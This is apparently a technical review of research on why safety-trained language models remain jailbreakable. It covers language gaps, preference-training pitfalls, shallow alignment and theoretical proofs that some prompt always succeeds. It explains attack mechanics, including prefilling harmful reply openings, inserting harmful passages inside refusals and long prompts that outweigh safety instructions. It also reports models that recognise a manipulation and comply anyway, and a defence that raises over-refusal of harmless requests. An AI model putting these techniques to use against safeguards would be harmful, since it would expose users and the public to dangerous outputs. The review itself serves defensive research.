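*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older multilingual test, MultiJail, on 13 newer models, collecting 81,900 answers in ten languages. The average unsafe rate was 24.5% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The difference between the two groups was under one percentage point for GPT-5.2 and two Claude 4.5 models, 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

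A developer can close the gap in safety training for ten languages and still leave it open in others. *LSR* (2026) reports refusal rates of about 90% in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages.

Translation can also weaken an attack. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 14 models elaborate jailbreaks that red-teamers had refined in English, along with professional Korean translations. On requests with no local references, the Korean versions scored about ten points lower for harm on average. When the researchers removed the jailbreak tactics and asked directly, the average difference in compliance shrank to about one point. On these direct requests, the five open models from outside Korea complied more often in Korean than in English, by six points on average. Attacks, like refusals, seem to be able to depend on the wording used to develop them.

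The same study, by Lee and colleagues, found some evidence that larger models can recognise manipulation without refusing the request. It examined cases in which a model's safety differed between two versions of a request. In roughly a third of those with visible reasoning, the model identified the manipulative tactic in its reasoning but complied anyway.

### What a comparison leaves open

Some of these failures may begin with the human comparisons. A comparison records that one answer is better than another, but doesn't cover the other answers the model could give. Suppose a model gives a preferred refusal 20% of the time, a clumsier refusal 10% of the time and harmful answers the remaining 70%. Training might lower the preferred refusal to 10% and the clumsier one to 1%, which would raise harmful answers to 89%. This would still count as progress on the comparison, because the preferred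 refusal would be ten times as likely as the clumsier one, up from twice as likely.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how training can go in this direction. Let g₁ be the gradient for the preferred answer, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises that answer's log-probability fastest. Let g₂ be the gradient for the rejected answer. One small step of DPO changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

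preferred: C × (|g₁|² − g₁·g₂)

rejected: C × (g₁·g₂ − |g₂|²)

where C is a positive number that depends on the step size. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C × |g₁ − g₂|², which is never negative, so the gap between the answers grows as intended. But each answer's own change depends on g₁·g₂, which measures how far the two gradients point the same way. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

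If |g₁|² is 4, |g₂|² is 9 and g₁·g₂ is 5, the changes are −C and −4C, so both answers become less likely. If the two squared lengths are swapped, the changes are +4C and +C, so the rejected answer becomes more likely, which is bad for safety training when that answer is the harmful one.

Entanglement is strongest when the answers share most of their words. The researchers trained a small model, GPT-2, to label the mood of short messages. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", training raised the probability of the correct one. When both answers ended with the same few words, that probability fell, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer.

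In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examined which answers gain the lost probability. In one experiment, they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", which often made "Yes" much more likely. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts by comparing pairs of answers, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop.

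These results apply most directly to DPO and similar methods. In RLHF, the pairwise loss trains the reward model, and PPO then uses that model's scores for whole answers, so it matters whether those scores stay stable when the wording changes.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, tested this on a small open reward model and the 160,800 comparisons Anthropic released for training helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of pairs, the model still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected, even after training. Many of these were probably close calls or labelling mistakes, since GPT-4 Turbo also tended to disagree with the human choice on the pairs the reward model kept getting wrong. The researchers then had another model reword a random 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features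 they checked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect.

A drop of three points is small, but Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found a larger one on safety comparisons in *reWordBench*. Paraphrasing the prompts and answers lowered a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy by 11.8 points. Training it to give paraphrases similar scores cut the drop to 3.9 points but also lowered accuracy on the original wording from 84.6% to 78.9%, so accuracy on the paraphrases improved by only about two points. Neither team traced a jailbreak to a reward model's mistake, so nobody knows how much of the gap in refusals these mistakes explain.

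### Whether scale closes the gaps

A more capable model should see through more disguises, so perhaps these failures will disappear as models improve. The difficulty is that it also understands more of them. For a disguised request,

chance of a harmful answer = chance of understanding the request × chance of complying once it is understood

Scaling up a model can raise its rate of harmful answers to disguised requests before lowering it. In a hypothetical example, a weak model understands 10% of these requests and complies with 90% of those, so it gives harmful answers 9% of the time. A better model understands 90% and complies with 60% of those, which raises the rate to 54%. An excellent model might understand nearly all of them and comply with 5%, which would lower the rate to about 5%.

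Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests encoded in Base64, against 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to interpret the encoding. But the most effective role-play attack succeeded less often on GPT-4 (75%) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%). Among small models, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports almost no correlation between size and average attack success (0.11). Larger models tended to do worse against two attacks written as meaningful prose, however, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50.

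Wei and colleagues also argued that scale can't resolve competing objectives, because the conflict is in the training objective. They pointed to InstructGPT's KL penalty and extra pretraining term. The KL argument seems weak to me, because at the published setting the optimal policy would almost never comply if the reward clearly favours refusal, even with the penalty. I think the conflict is more likely in the reward, which has to balance helpfulness against harmlessness on prompts where people might disagree. A larger reward model may balance them better, but it still needs comparisons that cover such prompts.

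The smaller language gap in newer models is the best evidence for optimism. It doesn't show that scale was responsible, because developers may also have added safety training in more languages. They can likewise train on disguised requests. The humanities benchmark offers a rough comparison between each company's stronger and cheaper models:

| Company | Stronger model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
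| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 15.6% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 25.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 30.2% | GPT-5.4 Mini: 22.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 73.2% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 77.5% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20: 77.2% | Grok 4.1 Fast: 54.2% |

The stronger model was safer than the cheaper one at two companies and less safe at the other two. Anthropic's cheaper model gave harmful answers about a third as often as Google's stronger one, so a company's safety training and filters probably matter more here than how capable its model is.

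## Why safety training mostly changes the first words of a reply

Even when safety training covers a request well, it can change little about the model's reply except how it opens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) calls alignment shallow if it changes the model's next-token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Such a model looks safe in ordinary tests, because a reply that opens with a refusal usually goes on refusing. But if something makes the reply open without refusing, safety training has little effect on the rest.

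### How deep refusals go

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then tested the effect of such openings on the pretrained Llama 2 model, which had no safety training, by fixing the first words of its replies. The model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a fixed opening, 16.4% when its replies had to start with "I cannot", and 2.1% when they had to start with a slightly longer apology. Pretraining text that starts as a refusal seldom goes on to help, so safety training can prevent most harmful answers by making a few opening words likely.

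To check whether safety training takes this shortcut, the researchers gave the safety-trained and pretrained models the same harmful requests with the same harmful answers, and measured the KL divergence between their predictions for each next token. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher on the first few tokens than on later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) reports that the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B was about 1.8 at the start of the reply and fell to about 0.5 within about 20 tokens. Safety training therefore changes the later predictions too, but much less.

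Qi and colleagues also made the safety-trained model begin its reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. Without a supplied opening, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers in this test. It gave one 42.1% of the time when they supplied five tokens, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. Only someone who runs the model, or uses a service that lets callers write the start of the reply, can do this directly. Someone using a chat window has to make a cooperative opening likely by other means, such as asking for one.

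If the model never learned to turn back from a harmful answer, developers can try teaching it to. For their recovery training, the researchers wrote example replies to 256 harmful requests. Half of the time the reply was a plain refusal. Otherwise it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then broke off and refused. The model learned to predict only the refusal, not the harmful text before it. Training on ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, helped keep it useful. The table shows the share of harmful answers for different maximum lengths of harmful text in training.

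| Harmful tokens fixed in advance | No recovery training | Trained on up to 5 | Trained on up to 25 | Trained on up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 8.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 30.6% | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 41.8% | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| 160 | 47.9% | 40.0% | 22.7% | 6.7% |

The full version worked well and lowered the model's win rate on a helpfulness test only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the protection doesn't extend much beyond the depth of the training examples. A model trained to turn back within five tokens was not much better than the original after 40 tokens.

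Recovery training helped less against attacks that work through the prompt. It extends safety training further into the reply but doesn't fill the gaps in what that training covers. The success rate of attacks using computer-optimised strings of text fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same 330 requests, and the rate for requests disguised as code fell from 82.5% to 53.5%.

### Why later words get little training signal

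RLHF trains a model on its own replies, and Qi and colleagues suggest that this is why the training mostly changes the first words. Once almost all of those replies open with a refusal, training hardly ever penalises what comes after a harmful opening.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, makes a stronger claim: once the opening has settled whether a reply is harmful, later positions get no training signal at all. The argument starts with a function that gives every complete reply a harm score between 0 and 1. Let h_t be the expected score after the first t tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might finish the reply. The next token may push this expectation up or down, but the average over possible next tokens is always the current value. A sequence with this property is a martingale. (A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the usual example.)

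The harm information at position t is the average squared change in the expectation when token t appears:

I_t = average of (h_t − h_{t−1})²

Because changes at different positions are uncorrelated, these terms add up to the total variance of the harm score.

Suppose replies have two words, and the first decides everything. With probability 0.3 it complies and the harm score will be 1, and otherwise it refuses and the score will be 0. Expected harm starts at 0.3. A complying word raises it by 0.7 and a refusing word lowers it by 0.3, so

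I_1 = 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

The second word changes nothing, so I_2 is 0.

The same structure appears in the gradient, which tells training how to adjust the weights:

gradient of expected harm = sum over t of the average of Cov(h_t, ∇ log P(token t | earlier tokens))

The second quantity in the covariance, the score, is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The formula comes from writing a reply's harm as the overall average plus the changes at each position. Changes at earlier positions don't affect how training adjusts token t, because they are already fixed and the score averages to zero. Changes at later positions don't affect it either, because they average to zero whatever token t was, so only the change at position t matters.

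In the two-word case, suppose training adjusts the log-odds that the first word complies. The score is 0.7 for a complying word and −0.3 for a refusing one, so its covariance with expected harm is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.3) × 0 = 0.21. At the second word, expected harm is the same whatever the model writes, so the covariance, and therefore the gradient, is exactly zero. The 0.21 at the first word equals the harm information there only because the example is so simple. Young proves that, in general, the size of the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the harm information at that position.

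Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the standard objective, so better optimisation or more data can't produce depth.

### Does the opening really settle the harm?

The mathematics is sound, but the result is zero only if every continuation the model might write after the opening is equally harmful. Language models give every token some probability, so a harmful reply always has some chance of turning harmless partway through.

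Now suppose that 10% of replies with a complying first word turn back at the second word and become harmless. The harm information is then about 0.170 at the first word and 0.027 at the second. The gradient has size 0.189 for the log-odds of complying at the first word and 0.027 for the log-odds of turning back at the second. The second signal is much weaker, but training could still use it.

The fixed-opening experiments suggest that the opening of a real reply leaves considerable uncertainty about whether the rest will be harmful. After five harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat still avoided a harmful answer 58% of the time. Some of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between requests. Young's theory applies to one request at a time, so the outcome for a particular request may be less uncertain than the average suggests. But differences between requests probably don't explain all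 of the variation.

The rarity of complying openings probably matters more. The covariance formula averages over replies the model itself writes, so the training signal at each position shrinks as the model becomes less likely to reach it. If training reduces the chance of a complying first word from 30% to 1%, the gradient for switching to a refusal after that word falls from 0.027 to 0.0009. The model is still just as likely to finish a harmful answer once it has begun one. This is Qi and colleagues' explanation, and it holds even if the opening doesn't determine the rest of the reply.

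The two explanations differ on whether the objective is at fault. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of a harmless reply over a harmful one by exp(λ), where λ is the weight on harm, even after a harmful first word. With λ at 5, the chance of turning back in the modified example would rise from 10% to about 94%. The best policy therefore changes later words as well as the first ones whenever turning back is possible and makes the reply less harmful. Training that samples only from the model's usual replies may never get near this policy, but training that deliberately starts from bad openings might, using the same measure of harm.

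Young also predicts that, when training ends, the KL divergence from the original model at position t will be at most proportional to λ² × I_t. This result assumes that λ is small enough for training to barely move the model. Dividing the usual objective by its KL coefficient β shows that λ corresponds to 1/β, which would be 50 for InstructGPT and 1,000 for Anthropic's early assistant. These values don't look small, though the comparison is loose because reward models don't score on a scale from 0 to 1. The zero-gradient theorem doesn't require a small λ.

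A model uses the same weights at every position, so training the first word also changes later predictions. Young shows that these side effects are unrelated to harm where the opening has already determined whether the reply is harmful. On that view, the divergence of 0.5 that Bach and colleagues found at later positions is weak evidence about safety.

Their next experiment suggests that the later differences are related to harm. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they compared its predictions with the pretrained model's at every step and penalised tokens to which the pretrained model gave a higher probability, which exaggerated whatever difference training had made. Harmful answers after a four-token harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with only small changes on most tests of ability. Exaggerating the later differences shouldn't have helped this much if they had nothing to do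 with harm. However, four tokens may be too few to determine whether an answer is harmful. In that case, the experiment contradicts only the idea that the theorem applies so early, not the theorem itself.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that changing the later parts of a reply requires a new training objective. It measures how much less likely safety training makes each token of an unsafe reply, as a difference in log-probability. Ordering the training as a curriculum raised the average difference over tokens 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, without a special penalty for failing to turn back. This shows that the training procedure can affect how deep the changes go, although making one particular unsafe reply less likely doesn't guarantee a refusal.

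### Rewarding the model for turning back

Young's own remedy is a recovery penalty. The developer chooses a set of harmful openings and, at each position, penalises the model for the probability that its next token isn't a recovery token. A recovery token is one that suggests a return to refusing, such as "Sorry". Because the developer supplies the openings, the penalty applies however rarely the model would write them itself.

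Where the harm gradient is zero, only this penalty and the KL term remain. The problem then has the same form as ordinary KL-penalised training, with a reward of s for recovery tokens and nothing for the others. Its solution is

log-odds of turning back after training = log-odds before training + s

If the chance of turning back starts at 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. A shift of 4 multiplies those odds by exp(4), or about 54.6, which raises the probability to about 36%. The same shift raises a chance of 0.01% to only about 0.5%, so a model that would almost never turn back needs a much stronger penalty.

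Young lets the shift shrink with depth to limit how far the model moves overall. If the shift starts at 4 and loses 2% at each token, it falls to about 1.5 by token 51, where it would raise a 1% chance to only about 4%.

These are properties of an ideal solution, and the paper contains no experiments. A real model has to approximate that solution across a huge variety of openings. A recovery token also doesn't guarantee a refusal, because a reply can apologise and then continue the harmful answer. Still, the theory helps explain why Qi and colleagues' examples worked, since they provide a training signal in places that ordinary sampling rarely reaches.

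### Momentum within a reply

Rarity is a weaker explanation for methods that train on fixed answers instead of the model's own samples. A DPO dataset can contain long harmful answers, so every later token gets some training signal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for DPO and for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

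Lyu and colleagues call the tendency of next-token prediction to continue in the direction the text has already taken "autoregressive consistency". Once a refusal is under way, its next word is easy to predict, so the model has little left to learn. When a model is trained to imitate an example, the gradient on the correct token's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient is 0.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that if p is close to 1 at all later positions, those positions contribute little to the overall gradient, and a limited number of small training steps leaves their predictions almost unchanged.

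Real text is less predictable than that. In two pretrained Llama models, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, but the paper treats probabilities of around 0.5 as high. At 0.5, the push is still more than half as strong as at 0.1. Autoregressive consistency may therefore explain part of the concentration on early tokens, but it probably wouldn't produce a steep concentration by itself.

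The paper's experiments are more persuasive than its proof. If models tend to continue whatever a reply has started, a harmful answer should be able to begin in the middle of a reply as well as at the start. To test this, the researchers inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it then gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time.

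They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training. The first used plain refusals. The second used refusals that followed harmful openings, as in Qi and colleagues' recovery training. The third used refusals interrupted by a harmful passage, placed at whichever of 32 random positions made the model most likely to continue the passage. The table gives the rates of harmful answers.

| Further training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
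|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from inserted passages | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training a model to recover from openings only partly taught it to recover from inserted passages. Training on inserted passages worked much better against those passages and about as well against openings. Both methods were less effective against openings of 100 tokens, twice the length used in training.

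This is consistent with Young, whose averages give almost no weight to passages that the model would hardly ever write. But it shows that the first few words of a reply don't always determine how harmful it is. The practical danger is greatest where an attacker can write part of the reply, as with open models.

### Making the decision before the answer

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to deeper training. If a few early tokens largely determine the rest of the reply, developers can use those tokens for an explicit safety decision. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then writes the reply.

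The decision is a plain label, so a simple rule can check it. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on scripted conversations. Half were harmless and half were attacks that spread a harmful aim over several messages, and the researchers already knew which were which. In the main version, the model earned a reward at the end of a conversation if its final decision was right and it had written some reply. No judge had to read the reply, so this training is cheaper than the usual methods.

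On five sets of multi-turn attacks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally gave safe replies 59.9% of the time on average. Asking the model for an assessment and decision, without any training, raised this to 66.3%, and training raised it to 90.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%. The trained Llama model gave safe replies to only 58.5% of the attacks written by people. All the attacks were fixed scripts, so these results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

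The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, which seems to understate it. On one test of over-refusal, the Llama model refused 54.4% of harmless requests, up from 30.0%, and Qwen refused 56.8%, up from 15.6%.

There is good evidence that the decision itself matters. When Ma and colleagues forced the untrained models to write "refuse", every reply was safe. Forcing "comply" made those models much less safe, but the trained models remained much safer than them, so training had changed the replies as well as the labels. Removing the decision line did far more damage than removing the assessment, which mainly helped the model avoid refusing harmless requests.

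The researchers also report that training spread its changes across the assessment instead of concentrating them in the first few tokens. That measurement is harder to interpret because they took it on ordinary replies by the original model, which contain no assessment.

The protection is still partly shallow. When Ma and colleagues forced the models to decide to refuse and then added the first tokens of a harmful reply, the models became less safe as the number of added tokens grew. Safety declined gradually in the trained Llama model, but with enough tokens the trained Qwen model was little safer than the untrained one. They designed the defence for attackers who control only the user's messages, and it seems much better suited to stopping them than to stopping anyone who can write part of the reply.

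### Why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Shallow alignment also helps explain why further training on harmless data can damage refusals. Chat models often learn to open with a stock pleasantry, while training examples for a task such as summarising start directly with the answer. Qi and colleagues found that this mismatch produces unusually large gradients on the first few tokens, which is also where refusals begin. Ten training steps on summarising data raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.1%, and ten on database queries raised it to 13.6%. Increasing the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps prevented most of the damage, leaving the rates at 3.8% and 3.3% after full training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 100 harmless examples raised attack success from near zero to as much as 85.7%, but a few safety examples could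 restore refusals, which suggests that the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points. The information about harm was still in place, since probes fitted before the fine-tuning could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly at the end of the request. But its connection to the start of the reply had weakened. At the last token before the reply, the gap between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in those 84 models, compared with 87% in the rest.

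## Arguments that some prompt will always succeed

Better training might fix many of the weaknesses described so far. But some theorists argue that at least one prompt will always defeat a model, however well developers train it to refuse. Most of the dispute is about the assumptions behind their proofs.

### A bad component that keeps some weight

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's expected score is the average over the sentences it might write next. They call their framework "behaviour expectation bounds" because it sets limits on that average.

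They assume that the model is a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

probability of a text = α × (probability under the bad component) + (1 − α) × (probability under the good component)

It is as if a random draw before the first word decided which kind of author would write the whole text. The bad author might represent the ruder or more malicious parts of the pretraining data. This author has to stay bad after every possible prompt, with an expected score no higher than some negative number γ.

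They also assume that α, the bad component's weight, is still above zero after safety training. This is easy to accept if the component exists at all, because KL-penalised training makes answers less likely without ruling them out.

Finally, they assume that a prompt can be evidence about which author is at work. Text that the bad component is more likely to write raises that component's weight, by Bayes' rule:

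odds of the bad component after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × (prompt's probability under the bad component) / (its probability under the good one)

Each new sentence must keep adding evidence, however long the prompt already is. If the bad component generates the prompt, the logarithm of this ratio must grow by more than some positive amount d per sentence, on average.

Suppose the bad component has a weight of one in a million and each sentence of the prompt multiplies its odds by ten. Its weight is then about 0.1% after three sentences, 50% after six, 91% after seven and 99% after eight.

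### How long the prompt has to be

Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, and that it needs no more than about

(1/d) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. In the example d is log 10, or about 2.3, so getting within 0.1 of γ takes at most eight sentences.

The logarithm of 1/α is worrying because it means the required prompt grows slowly as the bad component gets rarer. In the example, making the component a thousand times rarer adds only three sentences. The compliance rate worked out earlier from InstructGPT's KL coefficient was one in 10^108. If the component's weight were that small, 109 such sentences would still bring it to 91%, and current models accept much longer prompts than that.

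Some common safeguards only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer puts safety instructions before the user's message, the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's own polite replies, which count as evidence for the good component. Sampling n answers and returning the best one adds log(n)/d sentences to the required prompt, which is three for a thousand samples in the example.

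Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract a bad component from a real model, so as a stand-in they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable, then used text from that copy to prompt the original. The curve they fitted implied that about three sentences should be enough to make the original disagreeable, and the original did start to change at around that length. A standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence.

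The theorem concerns only the next sentence's score. A model could satisfy it by writing something nasty that doesn't give the attacker the dangerous help they asked for, and that wouldn't count as a successful jailbreak.

From their experiments, Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. Their estimate of d was about five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained one. If RLHF cut the bad component's weight from one in a hundred to one in ten billion, but raised the evidence per sentence from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100,000, two sentences would bring it to even odds both before and after RLHF.

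### Too many harmful answers to remove

The argument in *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, NeurIPS 2024) doesn't depend on a lasting bad component. The paper divides a prompt into a concept (what the user is asking about) and a query (how the user asks). An attacker can change only the query.

They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query affects how probable each one is. They also assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, and that the attacker can find queries that shift the model's answer probabilities towards harm by up to a distance ε. A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p. (This total is the harmful reachability of the prompt.)

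Their theorem concerns a model drawn at random from those that safety training might produce. It can be written as

chance that a jailbreak exists ≥ 1 − C × S

S is the share of all possible ways of dividing probability among the answers that would stay safe even after the attacker's shift. C is the greatest density of trained models anywhere in that safe region, compared with an even spread over all the possibilities. If there are n possible answers and h of them are harmful, then approximately

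S = 1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)), where a = (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p))

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 101 possible answers, 20 of them harmful, and a threshold of 10%, a is 3. An attacker with ε = 0.05 raises the total to 3.5, which leaves S at about 0.02%. If training scattered models evenly over the possibilities, nearly all of them could be jailbroken.

Safety training, by contrast, is meant to move models into the safe region. If it put every model there, spread evenly, C would be 1/S and the bound would be zero. More generally, if a fraction q of the models land there, C × S is at least q, so the bound can't exceed 1 − q. The theorem therefore can't rule out good safety training.

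Su and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to concentrate probability that heavily on safe answers, because harmful answers can take many forms and developers can write only so many safe ones. This makes the set of safe answers small, but a small set can still hold most of the probability. One stock refusal can have 99.9% of it even if there are a million harmful alternatives.

### A different anchor for RLHF

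The theory led Su and colleagues to a practical proposal, which they call E-RLHF. On a harmful prompt, the usual KL penalty keeps the trained model close to a base model that may often comply. E-RLHF compares it instead with the base model's answers to a safer version of the prompt, such as one that begins with a reminder about ethical standards. Harmless prompts stay as they are. The optimum becomes

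trained probability of y = base probability of y given the safer prompt × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In the earlier example, training cut compliance from 80% to 2.6%. If the safer prompt first cut the base model's compliance to 1%, training with the same reward gap and β would reduce it further, to about 0.007%. In theory, the safer prompt can eliminate some harmful answers, but only those the base model would never give in response to it, and real models give every answer some probability.

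The researchers tested the DPO version of this idea on two public sets of harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded, averaged over plain requests and ten kinds of attack.

| Training | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% |
| Modified DPO, least effective reminder | 41.9% | 29.0% |
| Modified DPO, most effective reminder | 37.0% | 20.9% |

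The reported gains of about 5 and 7.5 points are for the best of four reminders, which were compared on the same tests used to measure the gains. A developer who chose a reminder in advance might gain less. Helpfulness fell slightly, from 6.9 to 6.7 on a ten-point test, but attacks still succeeded on more than a third of the HarmBench requests.

### Refusal-escape directions

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) examines how a model processes a prompt internally. A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, and small changes to those numbers can make it more likely to answer or refuse. A refusal-escape direction is a change that makes the model more likely to answer without altering how harmful it rates the request.

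Let g be the gradient of the model's tendency to answer, this time for changes to the input instead of the weights. Then

escape direction = g − (the part of g that changes the model's reading of harm)

Suppose a toy model has two input numbers, g is (3, 4), and only the first number affects perceived harm. The escape direction is then (0, 4), so an attacker can raise the second number without making the request look less harmful. If g were (5, 0), there would be no escape direction, and refusal would depend only on perceived harm, at least for small changes.

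Chen and colleagues show how to divide an escape direction exactly among the model's parts. Some contributions come from the attention and feed-forward layers, which training can shape flexibly. Others come from normalisation (rescaling the numbers between steps), the connections that carry earlier results forward, and a mismatch at the end between the signal for refusing and the signal for harm. The attention and feed-forward layers have to cancel or block these other contributions to remove the escape directions.

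The claimed trade-off between safety and usefulness follows from a property of analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions that includes most of a language model's operations. If two analytic functions agree throughout one small region, they agree everywhere on the connected region where both are defined. So if the flexible parts perform exactly the cancellation needed on harmful prompts, that also fixes their behaviour on harmless prompts. If useful answers to harmless prompts require different behaviour, no setting of the weights can produce both the cancellation and the useful answers.

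The argument depends on the word "exactly", as did Young's argument that later positions get zero gradient. The function 1/(1 + exp(−100x)) is analytic, so it can't be exactly 0 for all negative x and exactly 1 for all positive x. But at x = −1 it is about 4 × 10^−44, and at x = 1 it falls short of 1 by the same amount. A model could likewise come extremely close to meeting both requirements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough in practice, and that they haven't proved the two requirements conflict in every model.

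Their experiments covered five open models and five kinds of attack, with 100 pairs of plain and jailbroken prompts for each combination. They moved gradually from each plain prompt to its jailbreak and found that nearly all of the push towards answering came from the escape direction.

This result may be partly an artefact of the measurement. For each pair, the researchers represented perceived harm by a single fixed direction calculated from the plain prompt. That direction has no component at the positions where the jailbreak adds tokens, so any influence of those tokens on refusal counts as escape, even if they did make the request seem less harmful. A separate measure of perceived harm or a comparison with failed attacks would be a better test, and Chen and colleagues suggest both for future work.

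### Whether real models are mixtures

Any probability distribution can be written as a weighted sum of two others, so the mixture assumption is weak by itself. The stronger assumption is that one component stays bad whatever the prompt. For example, a model that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence 1% of the time can't be made worse by any prompt. It has no component that is always bad, because the probability of n bad sentences in a row is 0.01^n, which eventually falls below any fixed weight α.

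A model that could always return to good behaviour would also be partly protected. If it had at least a 30% chance of producing a sentence that scores +1 after every prompt, its expected score could never fall below −0.4. Recovery training encourages this, though nobody has shown that it works after every possible prompt.

The evidence on real models comes mostly from in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats the examples as evidence about a hidden concept. Recent work on jailbreak defences, such as *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), still makes this assumption.

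In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested a formula based on this idea on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. It fitted about as well as three formulas with no Bayesian basis, so the results are compatible with Bayesian updating but don't establish it. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the estimated starting weight of harmful behaviour, but enough examples of that behaviour in the prompt still brought it back, much as Wolf and colleagues would predict. In very small models trained on artificial data, however, DPO also changed what the models had learned about each task, so preference training may do more than reweight fixed components.

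*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found evidence against the Bayesian account. If the order of the examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions shouldn't change on average when it generates more examples and adds them to its input, because those examples contain no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated this requirement in some settings, particularly when they generated many examples.

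That result counts against simple mixtures in which each component generates every example independently. It doesn't refute the theorem, because a component in Wolf and colleagues' mixture may depend on everything written so far. But it weakens the assumption that each new sentence will multiply the odds by a steady factor.

Despite this objection, if a model has a persistent bad mode that prompts can bring out, making that mode rarer protects the model only slowly, because the prompt length needed to bring it out grows only logarithmically as the mode becomes rarer. The experiments with repeated examples suggest that some real models are close enough to this case for developers to worry.

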